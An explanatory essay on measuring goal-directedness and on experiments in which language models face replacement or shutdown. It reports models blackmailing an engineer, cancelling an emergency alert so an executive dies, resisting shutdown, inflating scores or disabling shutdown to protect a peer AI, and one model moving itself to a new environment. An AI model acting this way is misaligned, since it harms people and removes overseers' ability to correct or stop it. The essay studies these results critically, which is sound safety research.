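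The intentional stance works well for a dog near an unattended plate of food, because we know roughly what dogs want and can work out from that what the dog believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, so many combinations explain the same behaviour. When a model is only conversing, there is also no clear difference between saying something and doing it. If it writes that an engineer must be stopped and then offers to help the engineer, it isn't obvious which sentence to believe.

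*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. It defines a "device" as a system best described by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" as one best described by the function it optimises. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so a stone is a device. Both descriptions of a thermostat are about equally simple. For the network inside the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

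If an agent and a device are equally likely before anyone sees the behaviour, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The first probability is an average over a list of possible goals, and the second is over a list of possible rules. Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals was to reach a different balloon. Under each rule, the triangle's next move depended on what was in front of it and which way it had last moved.

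When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the odds that it was an agent were almost 100,000 to 1. The odds were higher on this run, even though the triangle was less efficient, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple rule would hardly ever have got there.

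The result depends heavily on which explanations are compared. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation favoured a device if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but overwhelmingly favoured an agent for the same path if the agent could change goals. A triangle that moved at random was classified as a device at about 12 to 1, because the method offers only two categories. Similarly, an observer who compares "it was protecting its project" only with a few simple reflexes will probably conclude that a story-continuing model is an agent, because the comparison omits the correct explanation, that the model is continuing a story.

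*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a similar ratio. It compares how likely a system's behaviour would be if it were generated in a more goal-directed way with how likely it would be if it were generated in a less goal-directed way.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score rather than a verdict. They start from a candidate goal and consider systems that pursue it with every possible degree of success. For each degree, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. They call the resulting score maximum entropy goal-directedness. With n actions to choose from, it is:

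Score = average of [ln(probability the best-fitting model gives to the action taken) − ln(1/n)]

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random would give ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because both are equally unlikely to behave that way by accident.

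One can read the score as the amount of evidence against random behaviour. If the builder can only comply or disable the account, a single choice can score at most ln 2, which means the goal predicts the choice twice as well as chance. With 100 possible actions, the maximum is ln 100, or 100 times as well as chance. A test that offers an AI only obedience or sabotage therefore gives weak evidence even against random behaviour. The score compares the system only with random behaviour, so a script that always disables the account gets the maximum if the engineer always poses a threat.

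Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence that a system has that goal. MacDermott and colleagues had simulated agents move optimally through a grid towards a target area beside a cliff. When they enlarged the area, the agents' goal-directedness score fell, because more ways of moving around would also have reached it. A builder that locks out an engineer by finding an obscure flaw in the access system gives better evidence of a goal than one that presses a button labelled "disable".

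Shah showed that any behaviour fits some utility function, so a measure of goal-directedness has to specify which outcomes the goal may concern. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's own actions, because counting them as outcomes would give every system that behaves predictably the maximum score. They therefore warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would reveal very little. But a system may score far too low if researchers leave out the outcome it is pursuing.

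### Changing what an action does

All of these methods have trouble with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the rock is very good at stopping the water if one considers only what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. This excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

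In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so 25% of the time the mouse slides to the side opposite the one it chose. Choosing right gets it the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice became so slippery that the mouse slid to the opposite side 75% of the time, choosing right would succeed only 30% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice would then choose left.

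Researchers could test the stadium builder by changing the access system so that disabling the engineer's account automatically shuts down the site, and telling the builder about the change. They should then check that it can predict the shutdown, since it might otherwise disable the account through a misunderstanding. If it can predict the shutdown and still disables the account, it probably isn't doing so to keep the site open.

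Under this definition a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same about AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would produce different behaviour, but the finished system usually won't adapt to a new environment. The antivirus software fits this pattern, since its makers would change it if locking files away started to crash computers. A language model is harder to classify, because its weights stay fixed but it can respond to new information in a prompt.

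### Goals relative to a list of candidates

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want the cheese now or be happy to eat it tomorrow. One can always add another detail to the goal, and there is no general way to tell whether it belongs.

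The same problem arises when the builder disables the engineer's account. The builder's goal might have been to finish this stadium, to keep running, to stop anyone from changing its instructions, or to score well on what it took for a test. Clark accepts that a measure of goal-directedness shows only that some objective fits the behaviour, not that the objective is the agent's own. He replies that the measure at least makes the interpretation explicit, and that his argument about human override doesn't require identifying the correct objective.

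That reply is reasonable for Clark, who wants to know what follows if a system has a lasting goal, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a particular system has one. Still, the answer isn't arbitrary just because it depends on which candidate goals are considered. Developers don't need to distinguish between two goals that predict the same behaviour in every situation. When the predictions differ, developers can create a situation that tests them. For example, "finish this stadium" and "keep running" predict different behaviour from the builder once the stadium is finished. Such a test can still only support one goal over the other candidates considered.

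Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the standard measures assume one agent in an environment that doesn't react strategically. This matters particularly for threats, because a threatening agent usually does react strategically. If two mice are competing for the same cheese and one walks away, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on how the other decides, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by scripting the engineer's behaviour, but then they learn less about how the system would treat a real engineer who was watching it.

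### What evaluations of language models have found

Everitt and colleagues separate a model's willingness to pursue a task from its ability to do it. They define goal-directedness as:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give a tower of 15 cm on average, and making full use of the model's measuring skill would give 18 cm. If it builds towers of 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

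Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's full capability by testing the parts of a task separately. In the tower task, each measurement of a block was slightly wrong, and the models knew they could measure again. The researchers recorded how accurately a model estimated a block's height when it had nothing else to do, then simulated how well it would choose blocks if it estimated heights that accurately. Other tasks required models to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while random errors and Wikipedia excerpts interrupted them.

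The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

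The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general property of a model. However, these models are several generations old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the results of their own actions. The evaluation also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing a preference for short answers that it learned in training.

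This kind of score could still help to interpret the removal of a threat. It would be surprising if a model that won't measure a block twice for the sake of its tower disabled an engineer's account to protect that tower. If a model scored low, the explanations involving the script and the thriller would therefore deserve more attention. A high score would make the protective explanation more plausible without establishing it. In one test, a tower kept collapsing and the models could either rebuild it or give up. Rebuilding shows persistence after an accident, but nobody had asked the models to stop, so the test doesn't show how they would respond to such a request.

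Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs called probes to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They placed the model and its goal in roughly the right areas but often missed walls. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have happened because the model represented the grid inaccurately.

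Similar probes might one day show whether a builder represented the engineer as someone about to halt its project. If it didn't, it can't have disabled the account for that reason. But finding such a representation wouldn't prove that the representation caused the builder to disable the account. When Arghal and colleagues altered their model's internal activity at the positions their probes had read, one layer at a time, the model's moves didn't change.

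### From a subgoal to the goal behind it

Suppose the stadium builder disables the account only when the engineer is about to halt the builder's own site and it has no harmless alternative, however the message describes the situation. This is good evidence that it was protecting the project, at least in situations like those tested. Whether it has the subgoal of keeping the engineer out depends on whether the project needs it, just as fetching the key mostly depended on the door.

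Disabling the account is much weaker evidence about the builder's final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, its behaviour will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. If disabling the account helps the stadium only by keeping the site open, the builder will look at least as determined to keep the site open as to finish the stadium, and an observer could easily mistake this instrumental goal for the final one.

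Researchers can test whether an AI system building a stadium resists being halted because it wants the stadium finished or because it wants to stay in operation. They could offer to have a different contractor finish the stadium after the halt. A system that wanted the stadium finished should accept, provided it trusted the contractor, while one that wanted to stay in operation should still try to prevent the halt.

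Whether the builder is a goal-directed agent depends on how it behaves in situations unlike those in which researchers first inferred its goal. They might have it build a library and a bridge, and threaten each project with a budget cut or a rival bidder. If the builder protects each project but stops as soon as the client cancels it, its behaviour is better explained by serving the client than by an attachment to buildings, and disabling the account was no sign that it would resist its client. If it keeps protecting projects that nobody wants any more, disabling the account looks much more like something the agent in the catastrophe argument would do.

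## What AI systems do when something threatens their task

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments in which a language model is given a task and then learns that someone plans to replace it, switch it off or shut down another AI. None has involved a task as large as building a stadium, and most are simulations in which the model's emails and commands affect nothing outside the test.

### The engineer's affair

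The best-known experiment comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. Some emails implied that the model would soon be taken offline and replaced, and others revealed that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer". According to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, it did so in about 84% of cases, when it had no conventional way of staying in service.

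In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study of 16 leading models from several developers. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, also titled *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the researchers gave the models harmless business goals, such as a vague instruction to serve American interests, and let them send emails. Every model misbehaved in some way.

The study tested two possible causes separately. One was a goal conflict, in which the company no longer wanted what the model had been working towards, and the other was the threat of replacement. When there was a goal conflict but no threat, models sometimes leaked confidential documents to a competing firm. To test a threat without a conflict, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement had exactly the same priorities but performed better. Most models still resorted to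 blackmail. A reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), which examines a different experiment, quoted this result as evidence that models resist shutdown even without a specific goal to protect.

The result is some evidence against the view that models attack threats to finish their task, because they did so even when a replacement was ready to finish the same task. But some models may still have treated the replacement as a conflict, since they wrote that nobody could verify its priorities. Others wrote that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. A few wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that permitted it. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up, but could not say how much each contributed.

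Blackmail is also a borderline case of threat removal. It leaves the engineer alive, employed and able to press the button, but threatens them with harm if they do. In Clark's terms, it is closer to influence than to removal.

In another of Anthropic's scenarios, the model monitored emergency alerts and could cancel any that seemed unimportant. The executive who planned to replace it became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, which set off an alert. News Ghana reports that the models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time on average, leaving the executive to die. DeepSeek R1 did so in 94% of cases, and reasoned that this would guarantee the executive could not replace it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that consistently accepted being replaced.

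DeepSeek R1's reasoning is exactly what the argument for threat removal predicts. But to know how many of the cancellations the threat caused, one would need to compare their number with the number when the trapped person had no plan to replace the model.

The set-up also pushed the models towards harm. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic acknowledges this about the blackmail scenario in its supplementary materials. The scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, went further in an earlier study. It told models that nothing mattered except their goal and that they should achieve it "at all costs", then gave them a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that disabled it was arguably following its instructions.

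Anthropic's scenario made persuasion nearly worthless and then measured whether models chose something more harmful. This design can show that a model is capable of blackmail and will sometimes choose it when the alternatives are poor, but not how often the model would choose it at an ordinary company, where it could write to the engineer's manager or ask for a delay.

### A list of maths problems

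Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models in a much simpler situation. It asked them to solve a series of maths problems and to request each new one by running a command. Partway through, the models received a warning that the next request would trigger a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports the results of Palisade's shutdown tests on 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When Palisade told them to allow themselves to be shut down, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade made clear that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when Palisade told it that shutdown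 took priority over any other instruction.

Accounts of Grok 4's results differ. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives a rate of about 90% even with the strongest instruction. The position of the instruction may explain the gap. According to News Ghana, Grok 4's rate rose from 72% to 97% when Palisade moved the instruction to stop from the user's message to the system prompt. The system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions and is supposed to carry more authority. A wish to survive would probably not depend on where the instruction appears.

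Thorstad doesn't find the high initial rates surprising, since Palisade had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also notes that resistance in this test harmed nobody, that it was one study of one task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. The last point holds only for the versions with an instruction to comply. Without one, two other leading models resisted almost every time, and developers won't always think of the instruction they need.

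### Unclear instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. They rebuilt the test and ran several versions 1,000 times each on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down.

| What the model was facing | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown warning during the task | 7% |
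| The same, with advance notice that it must comply | 84% |
| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown comes before the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same clear statement, and news that a newer model would replace it after a complete wipe | 100% |
| A request to shut down after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

With the clear statement, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, whether or not they expected to be wiped. They complied every time the request came after the task, too.

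The 7% figure overstates how often the model resisted shutdown, because this strict test also failed the model for trying to submit its answers early or save its work before stopping. Some of the other failures did involve tampering with the shutdown mechanism.

Asking for the shutdown after the task is the most informative change, because it distinguishes resisting shutdown to finish the work from resisting it to keep running. All three models stopped when asked this way. When Gemini had advance notice of a shutdown and still did not comply, its written reasoning always mentioned completing the main task or avoiding the loss of its progress.

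Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that this experiment provides little evidence of a survival drive, though they don't rule one out. They also don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. A system that never fails in 1,000 runs could still fail on rare occasions. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, 1,000 runs would contain no failures about 5% of the time.

Palisade's researchers also think that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour, so the two groups disagree less than their headlines suggest. But Palisade later found that models resisted shutdown more when told that they would "never run again" afterwards. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* quotes Palisade admitting that it lacks "robust explanations" for the behaviour. The wording may have triggered a drive to keep running, or it may just have made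 the scenario more dramatic.

In Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite*, the psychologist Peter Marshall similarly cautions that nobody concludes a robot vacuum cleaner wants to live because it returns to its charger when its battery is low. He considers it an open question why models in Palisade's larger experiment still sometimes resisted shutdown after they had clear instructions.

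### Whether it matters that the goal came from the user

In the comments under the DeepMind study, one reader argued that the researchers had explained the resistance without making it less worrying. According to the reader, the models resisted shutdown because preventing it helps with almost any task, and a clear instruction stopped them because current models also have a strong tendency to follow instructions. The reader added that nobody can write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a more capable model might find.

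A DeepMind researcher replied that a model that protects the task someone has just given it is importantly different from a model with its own goal that it carries from one conversation to the next. If the goal comes from the prompt, developers can add a rule that certain things always take precedence. The critic answered that the goal needn't persist. If a system received a new goal every morning and worked out each time that it should stop people from switching it off, an observer would see it resist shutdown just as consistently as a system with one permanent goal.

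Both points are right, but they concern different risks. The stadium builder doesn't need a lasting goal of building stadiums to lock out an engineer during one project. However, a builder that takes its goals from its client will also take the client's limits, if the client states them and the builder gives them enough weight. The experiments show such limits working on a short task with one obvious way to misbehave, but not whether they would hold in a project that lasts months and can go wrong in hundreds of ways.

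Another reader doubted that the original instructions were so unclear, and asked whether you would hide your pen during a maths quiz if your teacher had told you to let anyone who wanted it take it. The researchers instead compared the test to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

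### Lessons from apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare studies of scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

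Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the AI research. Much of it relies on anecdotes. Many studies lack a hypothesis and a proper control condition. It is often unclear what would count as scheming. And researchers describe models as knowing, wanting or pretending when the results don't justify it. Summerfield and colleagues stress that they take the risks seriously and that not every criticism applies to every paper.

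One proposal is to replace the shutdown test with a harmless equivalent, in which researchers tell a model to recommend dessert A but also tell it that dessert B is better. The model may recommend A on some runs and B on others, and nobody would interpret that as a threat to humanity. A model that has to both finish its problems and shut itself down faces a similar contradiction. Before concluding that it has a preference about shutdown, researchers should check whether its behaviour is just as inconsistent in the dessert test.

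They also compare a language model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't predict how the actor will behave offstage. This is a good objection to inferring a model's goals from a blackmail scene, but a model with access to real email could still do harm while playing the part.

Later work has answered some of these complaints. Summerfield and colleagues could find no formal peer review for the main studies they discussed, but a journal has since published Palisade's. They also asked for comparisons like Anthropic's condition without a goal conflict and DeepMind's test of shutdown after the task, although these two support different conclusions. Researchers who present a single alarming case often call it an existence proof, meaning it shows that something can happen, not how often. That is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but it doesn't justify citing them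 as evidence of the goals models usually have.

### Arguing for one's own job

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models judged inconsistently, rather than whether they committed sabotage. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement.

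Suppose the new system is 1.5 points better. It could be reasonable either to switch or to decide that the improvement isn't worth the trouble. But if a model recommends keeping the old system when given the role of the old system, and installing the new one when given the role of the new one, its role must have changed its answer. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which this happens.

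The rate exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The inconsistency was most common when the improvement was under two percentage points, which left the most room for argument. Models in the old system's role often invented switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when in the other role.

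Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge as outsiders whether to replace the old system. When the new system was only slightly better, models in this role often preferred to keep the old one, so some reluctance to switch is reasonable. Across the scenarios, though, models playing the newcomer gave answers close to the outsider's, and the most biased models disagreed with the outsider mainly when they were about to be replaced.

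This test is better controlled than the blackmail scene, but the behaviour is much milder. The models recommended keeping themselves, and had no opportunity to do anything to the people deciding. They may also have been arguing for the side they were given, as a lawyer does for a client, without wanting to be kept for its own sake. A low self-preservation score isn't necessarily a good sign, because in a test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse results.

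Models can also learn to argue for their survival from the examples that developers train them on. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on single answers that treated their continued operation as worth preserving. One answer, to the question "Are you alive?", explained that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a separate model scored the replies for self-preservation. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for clearly arguing against shutdown, although the model neither refused nor deceived anyone. A model that talks about protecting its work may therefore be repeating a style of answer rather than reasoning that staying on would help it achieve a goal.

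### Protecting another AI

In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models also protect other AI systems, a behaviour they called peer-preservation. They tested seven models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI.

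Some models inflated the other system's performance scores, interfered with the shutdown or copied the system elsewhere, although nobody had asked them to protect it. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown mechanism in up to 95% of trials and copied a trusted peer in up to 97%. These are the highest rates for the most extreme model, so they are weak evidence about the other six.

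The usual argument that AI systems would resist shutdown doesn't explain peer-preservation well. The stadium builder has an instrumental reason to protect the system that orders its steel, but none to protect a stranger's chatbot. Models might have learned from human writing that one doesn't betray a colleague, or from science fiction that machines side with each other. The researchers define peer-preservation by what the models did and make no claim about their motives. If such loyalty is common, it would weaken any plan in which one AI supervises another, even if the loyalty served none of the supervisor's goals.

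### Stopping in the middle of real work

The largest test of current models is much less dramatic. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work, then recorded what a model did next. The recordings came from two sets of programming and computer tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with AI assistants. One of the researchers is Elliott Thornley, whose theorems about shutdown buttons came up earlier.

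Each of seven models received six kinds of request at ten positions in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 tests in all. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to verify that the request came from its operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In a third test they planted a fake stop request in a file or database that the model read during its work, so that stopping was the mistake. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

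| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

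Anthropic's Fable 5 looks fairly disobedient in the middle column but perfectly obedient in the column before it. It seems to have ignored requests that could have come from anybody. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for its operator, but it also stopped for most of the impostors. If a model has no way to check who is speaking, an evaluation can't easily distinguish resistance from caution. The signature check came with a reminder about how to use it, which may account for part of the improvement.

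Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures, or under 1% of all tests, came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was real, then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model simply issued its next command.

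The timing of the failures suggests that the models failed for different reasons, and only DeepSeek's pattern looks like an attachment to finishing the task. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end, when more responses mentioned that the work was almost done. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it became less likely to call the request suspicious.

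In all three settings, models were most likely to stop when the message said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. They then mostly behaved like the builder that archives its drawings after a cancellation. On SWE-chat, they carried on in only 0.3% of these tests, compared with 2.7% when someone just told them to stop.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the prompt, and that a model which talked its operator out of ever sending a stop request would get a perfect score. Their models also had no opportunity to act against the operator. A model that fails to stop resists a threatening agent but leaves that agent able to try again.

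### Whether the models believed it

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that thinks the danger is real. In the DeepMind experiment, suspicion seems to have made Gemini less obedient. In a third of the runs where it had no advance notice and failed to comply, Gemini considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With advance notice it failed less often, but it considered this possibility in 89% of those failures.

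Suspicion of being tested can also lower the rate. Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation" to the prompts for two versions of Qwen3-30B. The rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7% in the version that reasons at length before answering, and barely changed in the other. The drop may be partly noise, since the reasoning version's rate without the added sentence varied by about 15 points between runs. Even so, researchers can't correct for suspicion by assuming that it always raises, or always lowers, the measured rate.

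Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each recording was to come from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat. Genuine conversations averaged 0.81, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests were about as realistic as actual use. That makes their low failure rate more informative than the same rate on an obvious test. But Summerfield and colleagues had already warned that recognising a transcript as a test isn't the same as recognising that one is being tested, and the models making the estimates weren't the models under test.

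### Outside the simulations

A few cases come from real use. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes an internal OpenAI model that worked as a researcher's assistant. The model read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance, and considered arranging for something outside the instance to restart it. It dropped the idea, wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to a new environment.

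Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't consider this misalignment, but said that a model which prepares for its own shutdown could make other incidents worse. The model had an ordinary reason to keep its work going, and it could ask a person. Anthropic's blackmail scenario had removed that kind of option. The case shows why any account of what a model did should include the alternatives it had, though one case can't show how often models choose to ask.

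The most serious incident of 2026 occurred in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. They harmed outsiders while pursuing a task, but the incident did not begin with a threat to them, so it is not an example of AI systems eliminating a threatening agent.

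| Study | Threat present | Goal conflict present | Response | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, blackmail without a goal conflict | Replacement by a better model | No, according to the emails | Most models still blackmailed | Distrust of the emails; a plot that invites blackmail |
| Anthropic, server room | Replacement by the trapped executive | Yes | Models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time | Role-play in an extreme scenario |
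| Palisade, maths problems | Shutdown during the task | Yes, between finishing and stopping | Three leading models resisted 88–95% of the time without an instruction to comply | Unclear priorities |
| Rajamanoharan and Nanda, clear priorities | Shutdown, wiping and replacement | Yes, but the prompt settled it | No resistance in 1,000 runs | Clear instructions may hide a weak preference for staying on |
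| Rajamanoharan and Nanda, after the task | Shutdown | No | Full compliance | The models may have recognised a test |
| Migliarini and colleagues | Replacement by a better system | Only between the two roles | 13 of 23 models favoured their own role in over 40% of scenarios | Arguing the side the prompt assigned |
| Berkeley and Santa Cruz, peer-preservation | Shutdown of another AI | Yes, between the order and the peer's survival | Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown in up to 95% of trials | Norms about colleagues; science fiction |
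| Biyani and colleagues | A request to stop mid-task | Yes, between finishing and stopping | Models failed to stop in 0.8–3.6% of tests | Doubt about who sent the request |
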